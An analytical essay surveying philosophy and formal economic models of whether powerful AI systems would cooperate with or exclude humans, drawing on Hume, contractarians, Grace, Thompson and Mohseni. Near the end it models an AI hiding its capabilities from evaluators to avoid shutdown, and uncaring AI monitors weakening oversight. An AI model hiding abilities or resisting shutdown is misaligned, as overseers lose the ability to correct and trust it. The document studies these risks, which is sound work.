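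Farmed animals are a useful test because they can neither bargain nor argue, and the case for them has been public for a long time. In 1981 Singer wrote that the circle was only just beginning to extend to animals. In 2025 McCluskey judged that people were mostly aware of the ethical concerns about factory-farmed chickens, but that cost seemed to influence their behaviour more than ethical insight did. His impression is that greater wealth has made people treat cats and chickens slightly more ethically, but greater intelligence hasn't. This is only one writer's impression, but it fits the fact that most people who know about the conditions still buy the chickens.

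Another cause, McCluskey suggests, is that people protect animals partly to show other people that they are cooperative. Showing this has become more useful as people have left small towns and begun to deal more with strangers. It would also explain why people favour dogs over octopuses, since dogs can show gratitude and other people easily notice how someone treats a dog. McCluskey sees no obvious reason why superintelligences would use kindness to weaker beings to impress each other.

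The circle of concern has sometimes narrowed again when kindness required more sacrifice, which we would not expect if insight alone had widened it. Gwern notes that Americans condemned waterboarding as torture and punished Japanese who had used it in the Second World War, but used it themselves after the attacks of 2001. He also doubts that the United States stopped executing traitors because it became more humane. The country has friendly neighbours, two oceans and an enormous military, so a traitor today can do little to help anyone invade it.

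The record probably reflects all three causes in different proportions. Argument seems to have mattered in Myrdal's case, and cost seems to matter more for chickens. The difference matters for AI systems because wealth and low costs make it easier to act on concern that an agent already has, but do nothing for beings it doesn't value at all. A shopper who is indifferent to hens won't pay 50 cents for their welfare even if she becomes a billionaire. McCluskey therefore thinks that whether AI systems include humans will depend on things that are hard to predict, such as what dealing with humans costs them and whether they have altruistic goals. He writes in the follow-up that uncertainty about moral circles is probably enough to keep sensible estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe below 90%, but he thinks that getting down to 50% or lower requires analysing which goals developers are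 likely to train AI systems to follow.

### Understanding a reason and acting on it

Some philosophers think that if AI systems understood morality better than we do, they would also behave better. This view conflicts with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, or at least with its spirit. Leonard Dung rejects two arguments for it in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (2024).

One argument ties moral ability to general intelligence. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon reason that a superintelligence would be better than humans at every kind of thinking, including thinking about whether its goals make sense, so it should be able to see that making paperclips isn't worth sacrificing everything else. Peter Railton, citing the cognitive deficits of psychopaths, suggests that learning to respond to morally important features of a situation may have a common basis with learning to respond to evidence.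 An AI system that lacked the first ability would then probably be worse at the second.

Dung also reports computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists and intellectuals of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. Aaronson has argued that anyone who thinks intelligence and goals are independent in practice can't regard education as a means of moral improvement. But the scientists had human instincts and upbringings, and the Nazis had driven many of them out of their jobs. Education could also improve people by showing them what follows from concerns they already have, which wouldn't help an agent without such concerns.

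Dung accepts that a superintelligence might be excellent at moral reasoning. It might write the best ethics papers in the world and correctly answer any question about what it ought to do. But if its only final goal were to make paperclips, it would have no motive to act on those answers. It could reconsider that goal, but would normally have reason to protect it from change.

In 1739 David Hume argued that reason can direct our desires but cannot create or defeat them. Singer takes this challenge seriously, and he admits that although most people can reason, almost nobody gives strangers' interests as much weight as their own.

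People do sometimes change their final goals, however, and an opponent can ask why a superintelligence wouldn't. Dung suggests that humans' true final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people don't revise. This seems too narrow, given Bostrom's example of people who come to value a child for its own sake. Dung's second answer is more convincing: humans and AI systems are very different, and the process that gives an AI system its goals may have little to do with its ability to reason.

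Both sides of the dispute cite psychopaths as evidence. Railton thinks they show that moral and cognitive failings go together. Dung thinks they may be real examples of *amoralists*, people who understand morality very well and don't care about it. McCluskey thinks they count against Sumner because they can feel empathy but typically don't unless it serves their goals or somebody prompts them. His claim about their empathy comes from an answer by the AI search tool Perplexity, so it deserves little weight without better evidence.

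The second argument that Dung rejects comes from *metaethics*, the study of what moral claims are and whether they can be true. Olle Häggström combined three positions. *Moral realism* is the view that there are objective moral truths, and the denial of moral scepticism is the view that we can know them. *Moral internalism* is the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is thereby motivated to do it. If all three are right, a superintelligence would know what it ought to do and be motivated to do it.

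These positions are respectable, but few specialists hold them together. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards realism, and about 41% towards internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the real share is probably lower. Many internalists also hold a weaker version, on which moral judgements motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, or on which other motives can outweigh moral ones.

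Dung argues that Häggström's conclusion doesn't follow even from the strong version. Internalists accept that a professor of ethics could give excellent moral advice and feel no inclination to follow it. They say that she isn't making genuine moral judgements, perhaps because she uses the word "ought" without fully meaning it. They would say the same about a superintelligence that declared killing wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, but that wouldn't make it any less dangerous.

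A defender of Häggström could reply that a mind incapable of genuine moral judgement isn't superior to humans in every respect, and so isn't a superintelligence. But then the disagreement is only about the word "superintelligence", because a system without genuine moral judgement could still plan better than humans, build better weapons and run the economy without them.

Dung argues that to show that intelligent agents will be moral, one would have to show that an agent can't acquire certain abilities without having certain final goals. He thinks current training methods give some reason to doubt this. In *reinforcement learning*, a system learns to maximize a reward that its developers specify, and they can choose almost any reward. Some systems trained on video games have become highly skilled at going in circles forever to collect points instead of playing the game as intended.

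But a video game is a narrow task. Dung leaves open whether developers could train the much wider abilities of a superintelligence with just as many different rewards, and whether his reasoning applies to systems trained in other ways. An AI system might also come to care about people because its developers rewarded it for doing so, or because it learned from what people have written. Its concern for people would then depend on its training, and other developers could build an equally intelligent system without that concern.

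## The case that the strong cooperate with each other and leave out the weak

People who doubt that advanced AI systems would treat humans well can accept nearly everything optimists say about cooperation among equals. AI systems of similar strength may well trade, keep their promises to each other and avoid fighting. But the doubters argue that agents cooperate because of what they could lose otherwise, and that they lose nothing by ignoring a party that can neither help nor hurt them. Philosophers made this argument long before anyone applied it to machines.

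### Hobbes and Hume on unequal power

The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes observed in *Leviathan* that people are roughly equal. Some are stronger or cleverer than others, but "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", by plotting in secret or by joining with others in the same danger. Hobbes thought that without a government this would make everybody insecure, so even the strong had reason to want peace.

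Hobbes was writing about people, who all have to sleep and can all be killed with a knife. An AI system with copies in many data centres would survive the loss of any one of them, and it might be able to read the messages of people plotting against it. Humans could still join forces against it, but that would give it a reason to keep the peace only if they could win or do serious damage.

A century later David Hume, in *Of Justice*, asked what would happen without rough equality. He used "justice" mainly to mean respecting property and keeping promises, and he argued that people have these rules only because they are useful. People would not need rules about property if everything were as plentiful as air, or if they cared about strangers as much as about themselves. Likewise, nobody blames a shipwreck survivor for grabbing whatever might save him.

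Hume then imagined creatures who live among us and can reason, but are so weak in body and mind that they could never make us feel their resentment, however badly we provoked them. He thought "the laws of humanity" would require us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice and they could own nothing against our will. In his view, only our compassion would limit what we did to them.

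*Hume on Resentment* points out that Hume's creatures can obey orders, hand over their possessions and resent their inferior position. They are rational, but they fall outside justice because they are weak. If Hume is right, humans couldn't expect justice from a superintelligence merely because humans can reason.

Hume thought his example plainly described the relation between humans and animals. He wrote that Europeans in the Americas had been tempted to imagine themselves as far above the native peoples as humans are above animals, and had thrown off all restraints of justice and even of humanity. He added that in many nations men had reduced women to something like slavery. Men were strong enough to keep this up as long as they acted together, but Hume thought women could usually break up the men's alliance by charming individual men. Unlike the protection Hobbes described, this one depends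 on the strong failing to stay united.

### The problem for a morality of mutual advantage

Contractarian philosophers often explain justice as the rules that self-interested people would agree to because each of them gains. *Sharing with the vulnerable?* (Eriksson, 2022) gives an example with four people. A, B and C can benefit each other by cooperating, but D can't offer them anything they value. They would gain nothing by sharing with D, so on this account justice doesn't require them to share, even if D is ill or disabled and will starve otherwise. Many people think any theory with this result must be wrong about justice. Philosophers call this the Vulnerability Objection.

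People can also contribute by not harming others. A person who could rob the others makes them safer by not doing so, which gives them a reason to show restraint in return. The people most at risk of being left out are therefore those who can neither produce much nor do much damage.

Some contractarians accept that their theories leave such people out. David Gauthier, who argued that self-interested agents would choose to be constrained maximisers, wrote that animals and people born with severe disabilities "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". John Rawls, whose theory starts from society as a fair system of cooperation, set aside disabilities severe enough to prevent people from cooperating in the usual way. He added that we shouldn't expect an account of justice to cover every case of right and wrong.

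The economist Robert Sugden (2019), in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerablity Objection*, defends Hume along similar lines. Hume was trying to explain people's moral feelings, and he used "justice" only for the rules about property, its transfer and promises. He thought parents also had a duty to care for their children and the rich had a duty to help people in need. These duties came from natural sympathy, and Sugden sees no sign that Hume considered them weaker than the duties of justice. Eighteenth-century British parishes had a legal duty to support their destitute, funded by local property taxes. People outside Hume's rules of justice could therefore still be owed a great deal.

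Sugden's defence of Hume's theory works for beings who feel sympathy. An AI system without sympathy would have no reason of either kind to help the weak, so the defence doesn't weaken the sceptic's prediction.

The philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf has tried to extend justice to the weak without relying on sympathy. In his model, which Eriksson describes, people meet in pairs, and in each pair a provider decides how to share a good. The other person is either active, and can destroy the good if she doesn't like the provider's offer, or inactive, and can do nothing. Everybody is sometimes a provider and sometimes inactive, so everybody does better if providers always share half than if they share only with people who can retaliate. If a provider gives an innocent partner less than half, everyone else punishes the provider by offering him nothing and rejecting any offer he makes.

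A rule of sharing with everyone can benefit even people who are unlucky in their partners. A woman whose partner is inactive every time she is the provider still gains from the rule if she is inactive herself more than about 29% of the time.

Eriksson replies that this gives people a reason to share with people who are sometimes weak, but not with people who are always weak. Suppose nine people, each occasionally ill, produce 90 units a day, and a tenth person can never work. If all ten share equally, they get 9 units each. If the nine can tell who the tenth person is and share only among themselves, they get 10 each and can still support each other through illness. They could agree to punish anyone who refused to share with the tenth person, but Eriksson sees no reason why self-interested people would agree to that. Barnett's hope that AI systems will protect the weak because they expect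 to become obsolete is open to the same objection.

Other philosophers have argued that everybody contributes something. A person who can't walk may be able to do most jobs in a building with ramps, and Stephen Hawking was severely disabled and made great contributions to physics. Eriksson agrees that such examples show that cooperation would include more people. But self-interested people would build the ramps only if they expected to gain more than the ramps cost, and some people would still need more than they could ever produce. Another suggestion is that vulnerable people contribute by giving love. Eriksson objects that their survival would then depend on making somebody else feel loved, and that the other person could abuse them at will.

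*Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* distinguishes between the claim that a morality of mutual advantage can't protect the weak and the claim that it might not. Vanderschraaf answers the first claim with a model in which an arrangement that includes the weak is stable. The second claim matters more for predicting what AI systems would do, because arrangements that exclude the weak can also be stable, and the strong get more from them.

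### How much humans could claim

Suppose two AI systems produce 10 units when they work together, and neither can produce anything without the other. Humans can join them, but produce nothing without both AI systems. A division of the total is stable if no group of players could get more by working without the rest. Game theorists call the set of stable divisions the *core*.

Let *a* and *b* be the AI systems' shares and *h* the humans' share. The AI systems can get 10 units without humans, so a stable division has to give them at least that much:

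*a* + *b* ≥ 10.

If the total is still 10 when humans join, then *a* + *b* + *h* = 10, so *h* can't be more than 0. If the humans got 1 unit, the AI systems would have only 9 between them and would do better by leaving. If humans raise the total to 12, then *h* = 12 − (*a* + *b*), which is at most 2.

The humans might get less than those 2 units. The AI systems could also keep all 12, because the humans would get nothing by leaving. If all three players split the extra 2 units equally, the humans would get two-thirds of a unit. If the humans need 3 units to survive, no stable division gives them enough.

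In this example, humans can claim at most the total minus what the AI systems could get without them. The table shows how this limit changes with the circumstances.

| Situation | AI systems without humans | Everyone together | Most the humans can claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans add nothing | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Humans add 2 units | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| Humans add nothing, but could destroy 3 units if excluded | 7 | 10 | 3 |
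| The AI systems need human courts to trust each other | 4 | 12 | 8 |

The third row is a version of Hobbes's argument, since humans can claim a share only because they could do damage. The fourth row illustrates Dai's point that AI systems able to merge wouldn't need a law they shared with humans. Without that need, the humans' maximum falls from 8 units to 2. Evidence that AI systems would cooperate well with each other can therefore be evidence that they would have less reason to include humans.

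Humans can also weaken their own position by competing with each other. Suppose either of two groups of humans could supply the extra 2 units, and having both adds nothing more. The AI systems can produce all 12 units with either group alone, so neither group can claim anything. Humans as a whole still add 2 units, but they can claim some of them only if the two groups refuse to undercut each other. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) proves a similar result for suppliers who can replace one another.

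Rivalry between the AI systems could help humans. Suppose now that humans and either AI system could produce 8 units without the other AI system. If the three players split 12 units so that each AI system gets 5 and the humans get 2, the humans and one AI system have 7 between them and could get 8 by leaving. Under any other division, some pair could also do better by leaving. To stay, the humans and either AI system would together need at least 8 units, and the two AI systems would together need at least 10. These three requirements add up to 26 and count each player's share twice, so the players would need at least 13 units in total, but there are only 12.

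Each AI system would then have a reason to try to win over the humans, much as Hume thought individual men had a reason to side with women. But the AI systems would also have a reason to make a binding agreement not to deal with humans separately. If they could make one, the humans' maximum would be 2 units again.

### Why people don't trade with ants

People who suggest that AI systems might trade with humans often hear the reply that we don't trade with ants, because ants are so weak compared with us that they have nothing to offer, and if they did, we could just take it. The researcher Katja Grace disagrees. Ants could clean the insides of pipes or the outsides of skyscrapers, and we can't get that work from them by killing them. She thinks we don't hire them because we can't tell them what we want or what we would pay.

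Grace estimates that a million ants eat about $3 worth of sugar a day, and guesses that $5 would be enough to hire them. Judging by how fast meat ants strip a carcass, she thinks a colony could remove about 70 grams of crumbs a day, more than she would expect on the floor of a small cafeteria. Light cleaning by a human costs about $35 an hour in the United States. Even without hiring ants, we could gain by telling them they would get a plate of honey in the garden if they left the house. Unlike ants, AI systems can talk to us, so Grace concludes that their relationship with us won't be like ours with ants.

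Grace's argument shows that a very weak party can still have something worth buying. But being able to talk isn't enough for trade. Ants that understood the offer of honey might still come back a week later, and Grace acknowledges that they may lack the memory to keep a commitment. An AI system could similarly worry that humans are unreliable. If it thought one human worker in a hundred would sabotage its robots, it might prefer not to hire any.

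Communication also makes coercion easier. Slave owners could talk to the people they enslaved, and they used this to give orders and make threats. If ants could understand us, we could threaten them too, and we would have little reason to offer them honey when a threat was enough.

How much we would pay the ants to leave depends on the cost of removing them. If an exterminator charges $200, paying the ants anything less saves money, but if we can kill them for 50 cents, we won't pay them a dollar. A homeowner might also refuse to pay because it could encourage other ants to move in.

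Several of Grace's critics think the most important difference is whether the stronger side can build a replacement. We have no machine that can do everything an ant can. If a superintelligence could replace humans with cheaper machines, comparative advantage wouldn't save human jobs. Grace accepts that AI systems will probably be able to do everything humans do eventually, but she argues that they could become powerful well before then, and that humans might remain useful in a few niches for a while. I think this is the strongest part of her case, although it only supports trade for a limited period.

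Bees seem a better example for optimists than ants, because people depend on bees to pollinate crops and make honey, and would have trouble replacing them. If bees had worried 12,000 years ago about how powerful humans were becoming, their usefulness would have given them some reason for hope. People now protect hives from disease and predators, though they do so without negotiating with the bees.

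But beekeepers get what they want by controlling bees. They breed them selectively, move their hives, calm them with smoke and kill queens that don't suit them. They take the honey at the end of summer and leave cheap syrup in its place. The biologist Thomas Seeley has said nobody disputes that free-living bees have a better life. Usefulness hasn't protected every kind of bee, either. Only half of the bumblebee species found in Oklahoma in 1949 were still there in 2013.

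Humans also ignore a great many species. We don't trade with plankton, and we mostly avoid jellyfish instead of trying to wipe them out. Some optimists argue that greater power makes it easier both to destroy a weaker party and to avoid it, so we can't predict from power alone which will happen. This is a fair objection to the view that exclusion always means extermination. But humans ignore plankton mainly because plankton rarely have anything we want. We were just as indifferent to many rainforest species, and they lost their habitat when people wanted the land.

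### Unequal partners in nature and history

Biologists call a relationship between two species a *mutualism* if each does better than it would without the other. Some mutualisms between very unequal partners have lasted a long time. Mohseni argues that they last because the stronger partner either still needs the weaker one or controls its reproduction.

Legumes and their root bacteria depend on each other. The bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use, and the plant feeds them. A bacterium could save energy by taking the food and supplying little nitrogen, but legumes impose sanctions on bacteria that do this. Mohseni cites a 2003 study by Kiers and colleagues to argue that such sanctions require leverage. The plant can do without any particular strain if better ones are available, but it still needs nitrogen from somewhere. That need protects useful bacteria as a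 group much better than any one strain.

Mitochondria, which supply energy inside the cells of animals and plants, descend from bacteria that once lived independently. Most of their genes have since moved to the cell's nucleus, which gives the host control over the mitochondria. They have survived for a very long time, but they can no longer leave, and their survival depends on the host still needing them. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* acquired another way to do an essential job that its mitochondrion had done, and then lost the mitochondrion altogether.

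A cell can replace its mitochondria only through chance and natural selection, as *Monocercomonoides* did. An AI system that found humans took a lot of resources to support could deliberately search for a substitute, so the long survival of mitochondria is weak evidence about how long such a system would need humans.

Horses and mules in the United States worked in farming and transport until tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. Mohseni reports that most of the horse and mule population then disappeared. The animals had been useful for centuries, but that gave them no claim on their owners once they weren't needed. People still keep some horses because they value them for sport and company.

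Horses are an imperfect comparison for humans because they didn't own the farms, couldn't organise and had no say in whether anyone built tractors. Humans currently own the data centres and power stations that AI systems run on, and can see that AI systems might replace them. They could use this leverage to get better terms while they still have it. If they don't, the comparison with horses becomes more relevant.

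Human conquests are a closer analogy to humans and AI, since both sides can talk, make treaties and understand what they could lose. Colonists in the Americas wanted land, which they could farm without its inhabitants. So the useful labour and goods that native peoples could sell weren't enough to protect them, as in Yudkowsky's objection to comparative advantage.

Slave owners, by contrast, wanted labour, and needed the people they enslaved to get it. This gave them a reason to keep those people alive, but no reason to pay them fairly or set them free. So a weaker party that is hard to replace may still end up far worse off than if it had never met the stronger one.

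Hume wrote that Europeans in the Americas had imagined themselves as far above the native peoples as humans are above animals, which suggests he thought they had exaggerated the difference. A stronger party that underestimates how much a weaker one could help or hurt it may attack even when it would have gained more from peace. Humans would therefore also need AI systems to recognise whatever leverage humans still had.

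## How much leverage the weaker party must keep

Humans could bargain with a stronger AI system as long as it needed something from them or had reason to fear them. Two formal models of how much of this leverage would be enough seem to give conflicting results. The economist Thompson (2026) argues in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* that even a superintelligence that cared nothing for humans would usually stop short of taking everything. Mohseni argues that once humans lose their leverage, they will end up worse off than before AI unless AI systems care about them.

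### Punishing theft or moving away

Thompson imagines a superintelligence that wants only paperclips and needs zinc, which humans own. It can buy the zinc or steal it. In his most hopeful setting, humans are still strong enough to punish theft, for example by cutting off the system's electricity or internet access, and the system would rather buy zinc than steal it and be punished. But humans also lose something by punishing it. If they would lose 10 points by letting the system keep the zinc, and 6 by recovering it and punishing the system, they will punish it. The system expects this, so it buys. If they would lose 15 points by punishing it, they will tolerate the theft, so the system steals.

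Small thefts are therefore hard to deter. Thefts by a system that people depend on are also hard to deter, because cutting its power could hurt them more than losing the zinc. But Thompson's humans decide only once whether to cut the power. Humans who expected a series of thefts might accept a loss of 15 points now to prevent later ones.

Thompson then supposes that the system is too strong for any government to punish. Other equally strong systems control other areas, and humans can move some of their production to one that would take less from them. The local system can steal everything, or it can "skim", taking little enough that humans stay. Let *S* be what it gets from stealing everything in the first round, *s* what it gets in each later round once the humans have moved production away, and *T* what it gets in each round from skimming. With a discount factor of δ, skimming is at least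 as good as stealing when

*T*/(1 − δ) ≥ *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives *T* ≥ *S* − δ(*S* − *s*), which means

δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

If *S* is 10, *T* is 4 and *s* is 1, the system skims if δ is at least 6/9, or about 0.67.

| Discount factor | Value of skimming for ever | Value of stealing everything |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 11 |
| 2/3 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.9 | 40 | 19 |

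The system never trades in this setting. Thompson assumes that it gains less from buying zinc than from stealing even the little that remains after humans move production away. Patience only reduces how much the system takes, and humans get nothing in return.

Humans also need a better alternative. Thompson suggests that a rival might take less from them because it needed less zinc or was more benevolent. But the rivals could agree not to compete for humans, or they could merge, as Dai expects AI systems to do, and either would leave humans without that alternative.

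### A ruler without rivals

Thompson thinks humans could avoid the worst even if they were trapped. He borrows the economist Mancur Olson's idea of an *encompassing interest*. A ruler who takes a share of everything his subjects produce loses income when they produce less, so a superintelligence without rivals would have a reason to tax humans instead of robbing them. *T* is now the tax it collects each round, and *s* is what it can take from people who have lost everything and see little point in working hard. The condition is the same as before, so with the same numbers the system taxes if δ is at least 0.67, though it still never trades.

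Thompson expects such a system to be patient because it can make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. Some researchers have proposed giving AI systems only short-term goals to make them less likely to seek power, but he warns that this could lead powerful ones to steal more. Even a system that could last for centuries may be impatient. If it thinks there is a 50% chance each year that a newer system will displace it, its yearly discount factor is at most 0.5. In the example, with one round a year, it would steal everything.

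A patient ruler might also promise to limit its taxes. If people believed the promise, they would have a reason to produce more zinc because they would expect to keep more of it, and that could make the ruler richer too.

Thompson's conclusion depends on *T* being larger than *s*. Like Noah Smith, he thinks human work would stay valuable because the system would have better uses for its computing power than making zinc. The table shows how patient the system must be to prefer taxing humans if it can instead seize the mines and run them with robots, with *S* = 10 and *T* = 4.

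| What the system gets per round after seizing the mines | Least discount factor at which it prefers to tax |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.86 |
| 4 or more | none |

Suppose the robots bring in 5 points a round after costs. At a discount factor of 0.5, replacing humans is worth 7 points more than taxing them, and at 0.9 it is worth 15 points more. In this case, as with the captured warehouse, patience makes the stronger party harder to deter. Thompson's ranking of the payoffs rules this case out, so we can't use his model to estimate how likely it is.

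### Payment in advance

In the setting that Thompson considers bleakest, the system has only one opportunity to take from humans, so it has no interest in what they produce later. He adapts the economist Peter Leeson's model of trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa. Humans move first and can produce either plenty of zinc or just enough to live on. If they produce plenty, the system steals it. If they produce little, stealing isn't worth the effort, and the system can either ignore them or pay them now for zinc they will make later.

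Let *E* be the value of this trade to the system, *I* the value of ignoring humans and using its effort elsewhere, and β the value, when the system provides its side of the trade, of one unit of payoff at delivery. The system provides its side in advance if β*E* ≥ *I*. For example, if *E* is 6 and *I* is 3, β must be at least 0.5.

By the payoffs in Thompson's model, humans get their best possible outcome here if the system is patient enough to pay, although he describes them as worse off than under the ruler that taxes them. They can refuse to produce here, whereas the model of the ruler gives them no choices. That ability seems to protect them better than the ruler's interest in their future output does.

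That protection has limits. A system can't steal zinc that nobody has produced, but it can take the mine. The game also ends when humans deliver, so the system never gets a chance to take its payment back. That assumption makes sense if the system paid with vaccinations, which it can't reclaim, but less sense if it paid with gold.

The system might also force people to work. Thompson replies that a slave owner seeking the most output over the long run would have reason to provide food, healthcare and education, and no reason for pointless cruelty. This supports his claim that humans could avoid the worst outcome, but enslaved people would be unlikely to regard the arrangement as cooperation.

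Thompson concludes that a system will confiscate everything only if humans can't punish it, they can't escape it, and it is impatient. But in the example with robots, even a patient system can do best by taking everything once it no longer needs human work. Thompson does discuss a self-sufficient system that doesn't want human resources, and suggests that humans might pay it to pollute less. It is hard to see what they could pay with if it wanted nothing they had.

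### When a bargain leaves humans better off than before

Mohseni's standard is stricter than Thompson's. He asks when humans would be better off than they were before AI, their no-interaction baseline. Humans could avoid every outcome Thompson calls a catastrophe and still fall short of that baseline.

His model has one unit of resources. If humans get a share *x* of it, their payoff is 1 − e^(−*ax*), where *a* measures how productive resources are in human hands. Each addition to their share benefits them less than the one before. Before AI, humans have everything and *a* is 1, so their payoff is 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.632. AI raises *a* by making their resources more productive. If *a* rises to 10, humans need a share of only 0.1 to be as well off as before. Mohseni calls this break-even share *x*ₕ.

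Suppose the AI system doesn't care about humans at all. Its *independence*, θ, is the fraction of its full output that it could produce without their help. The damage that humans could do if bargaining failed, γ, is also a fraction of its full output. If the system agrees to leave humans a share *x* and they help it in return, it keeps 1 − *x*. If bargaining fails, it gets θ − γ. It therefore accepts only shares for which 1 − *x* is greater than θ − γ. Since humans need more than *x*ₕ, a deal can leave them better off than before only if

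*x*ₕ < 1 − θ + γ.

Humans may need a certain share to keep their workforce, institutions and infrastructure running. If this share is also below 1 − θ + γ, a deal that leaves them better off is definitely possible. Otherwise, it may not be. Suppose humans need 0.1 to be as well off as before, but 0.3 to keep supplying their help. If the system is 80% independent and humans pose no threat to it, their help adds only 0.2 to its output. It would have to give them 0.3 in return, so it won't make the deal.

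The table assumes that *x*ₕ is 0.1 and that humans can keep supplying their help with that share or less.

| Independence (θ) | Damage humans could do (γ) | Largest share the system would accept (1 − θ + γ) | Could humans be better off than before? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 | No |
| 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.15 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | No |

The system's capability doesn't appear in the condition. A system that becomes a thousand times more productive, but still depends on humans for half its output, has just as much reason to pay them. Mohseni assumes, however, that as systems become more capable, they will depend less on humans, and the damage humans can do will shrink relative to what the systems produce. If humans can destroy 5 units, γ is 0.1 for a system that could produce 50 units but only 0.001 for one that could produce 5,000.

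Even when the condition holds, humans may not get a good deal. A system with enough bargaining power will give them only the share needed to keep them working. If that share is 0.05 and *a* is 10, their payoff is 0.39, well below the 0.632 they had before AI. They would still accept if refusing left them with less. This can happen even if the system can't produce anything without them.

Mohseni works through an example in which a system gradually becomes more capable, more independent and a stronger bargainer. A deal that would leave humans better off than before remains possible until the system is about 67% independent. But humans fall below their old standard of living when it is about 34% independent, because its bargaining power has grown. Competition between AI systems for human partners would help, but no system would offer more than the 1 − θ that human help adds.

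### How much care could replace leverage

A fully independent system that humans can't damage has no selfish reason to leave them anything. Mohseni therefore asks how much it would have to care about them. He gives weight α to human welfare and weight 1 − α to the system's own goal, and lets κ stand for how much the system can produce for its goal with all the resources. Leaving humans a share of *x*ₕ costs it κ*x*ₕ and gives humans a payoff of 0.632. For the system to prefer this to leaving them nothing, α × 0.632 has to exceed (1 − α) × κ*x*ₕ. This means that α must be greater than

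κ*x*ₕ/(κ*x*ₕ + 0.632).

| Capability (κ) | Least care required when *x*ₕ is 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 |

A system with full bargaining power would need to care somewhat more. At a κ of 10, for example, α would have to be above 0.73.

These numbers depend on the units we use for paperclips and human welfare. If a system can make 1,000 paperclips, κ is 1,000 when we count single paperclips, but 10 when we count boxes of a hundred. The minimum care required then falls from 0.99 to 0.61, even though the system behaves the same way. A value of 0.61 therefore doesn't mean that a system is 61% aligned in any absolute sense.

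With fixed units, the care required still approaches 1 as the system's capability grows, but only if its goals are insatiable. Mohseni tested this by solving the model for thousands of parameter combinations. In some of these, the system had high independence and bargaining power, and humans would lose a lot from conflict. The median care required in those cases was 0.98 if the value the system got from its goal grew with its capability, and 0.51 if that value didn't grow. The exact figures depend on the parameter ranges he chose.

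A system might also care about a measurable stand-in for human welfare. For example, training might reward it for satisfying customers, even when some of them are satisfied for bad reasons. If its α is 0.9 but only half of that measure tracks actual welfare, it bargains like a system with an α of 0.82.

### Which humans keep leverage

An AI system may depend heavily on human work without depending on any particular human. Human groups that can replace each other therefore lose their leverage unless they bargain together.

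This matters for proposals to control AI through the supply of chips and data centres. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5% of the population controls the computing that the system needs. Even if the system doesn't care about them at all, this group stays better off than before AI until the system is 92% independent. The rest of the population needs an α of 0.81 when the system is only half independent, because Mohseni assumes they have less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict. If they matched the controlling group in both respects, they would need no care at that point. But the assumption seems reasonable if most people can easily replace each other, and control over chips could then protect a few people while leaving everyone else dependent on the goodwill of those few.

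### Stopping development in time

Humans could try to stop AI development while they still have leverage. In Mohseni's model, they stop if they expect the next, more independent system to offer them a worse deal than they have now. Both sides may lose out if humans stop, because the new system might produce enough to make everyone better off if it could make a binding commitment to share.

In another of his examples, when the AI system didn't care about humans, in 65% of cases they stopped development that could have benefited both sides. When it cared moderately (α = 0.8), the figure rose to 86%. Such a system gave humans an excellent deal at first, so they had more to lose, but it didn't care enough to offer an equally good deal later. These wasteful stops disappeared only when α rose slightly above 0.995.

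Humans also need to know when to shut a system down. Suppose they will shut down any system they find to be highly capable. Such a system would gain 100 points from being allowed to continue, and an evaluation has a 40% chance of catching it if it hides its abilities. Hiding then gives it 60 points on average, so it hides if the downsides of hiding amount to fewer than 60 points. A system that cares about humans does the same, because they would shut it down too. In the model, hidden capability is therefore no evidence that a system is misaligned. A strong enough aversion to deception would change this, since it would add to the downsides of hiding. Mohseni recommends not basing the decision to shut a system down on capability alone.

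### Whether caring systems survive competition

Developers copy some AI systems and retire others. Suppose caring systems leave 10% of their resources to humans, uncaring systems leave nothing, and each type grows in proportion to what it keeps. Mohseni shows that the uncaring systems spread unless sanctions take at least 10% of their resources on average. If monitors catch 30% of uncaring systems and take half the resources of each, the average loss is 15% and the uncaring systems die out. If monitors catch only 10%, the average loss is 5% and the uncaring systems spread. Sanctions must be stronger when caring systems leave more to humans.

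Drawing the monitors from the AI population can be dangerous. In this example, suppose monitors catch 30% of uncaring systems when nearly all systems care, and that this rate falls in proportion to the share of monitors that uncaring systems replace. Once a third of the systems are uncaring, the rate falls to 20% and the expected loss is only 10%. Beyond that point, uncaring systems take over. Even if all the systems care about humans to some degree, they may try to leave the work to each other, so one very caring system might not be enough.

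Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued informally that competition between companies would favour selfish AI systems. Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, reach a similar conclusion with a model of a market economy. In their model, if AI systems aren't perfectly transparent, machines that promote their own spread upset any efficient use of resources, and human consumption falls to catastrophic levels. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) likewise warns that prices stop directing resources to where they are useful when nobody can reliably tell such "mutant machines" from ones that work well.

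But selection can also favour systems that help humans. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) considers families of AI systems that share software and infrastructure, and so can all fail together. If humans prefer to restore the families that have helped them, helping makes a family more likely to recover from such a failure. Suppose a selfish family doubles and a helpful one grows by 80% every year, except for one year in ten, when a failure strikes both. Humans then restore half of the helpful family and a tenth of the selfish one. Over the ten years, the helpful family multiplies by about 99 and the selfish one by about 51. If humans restored half of each, the selfish family would multiply by 256.

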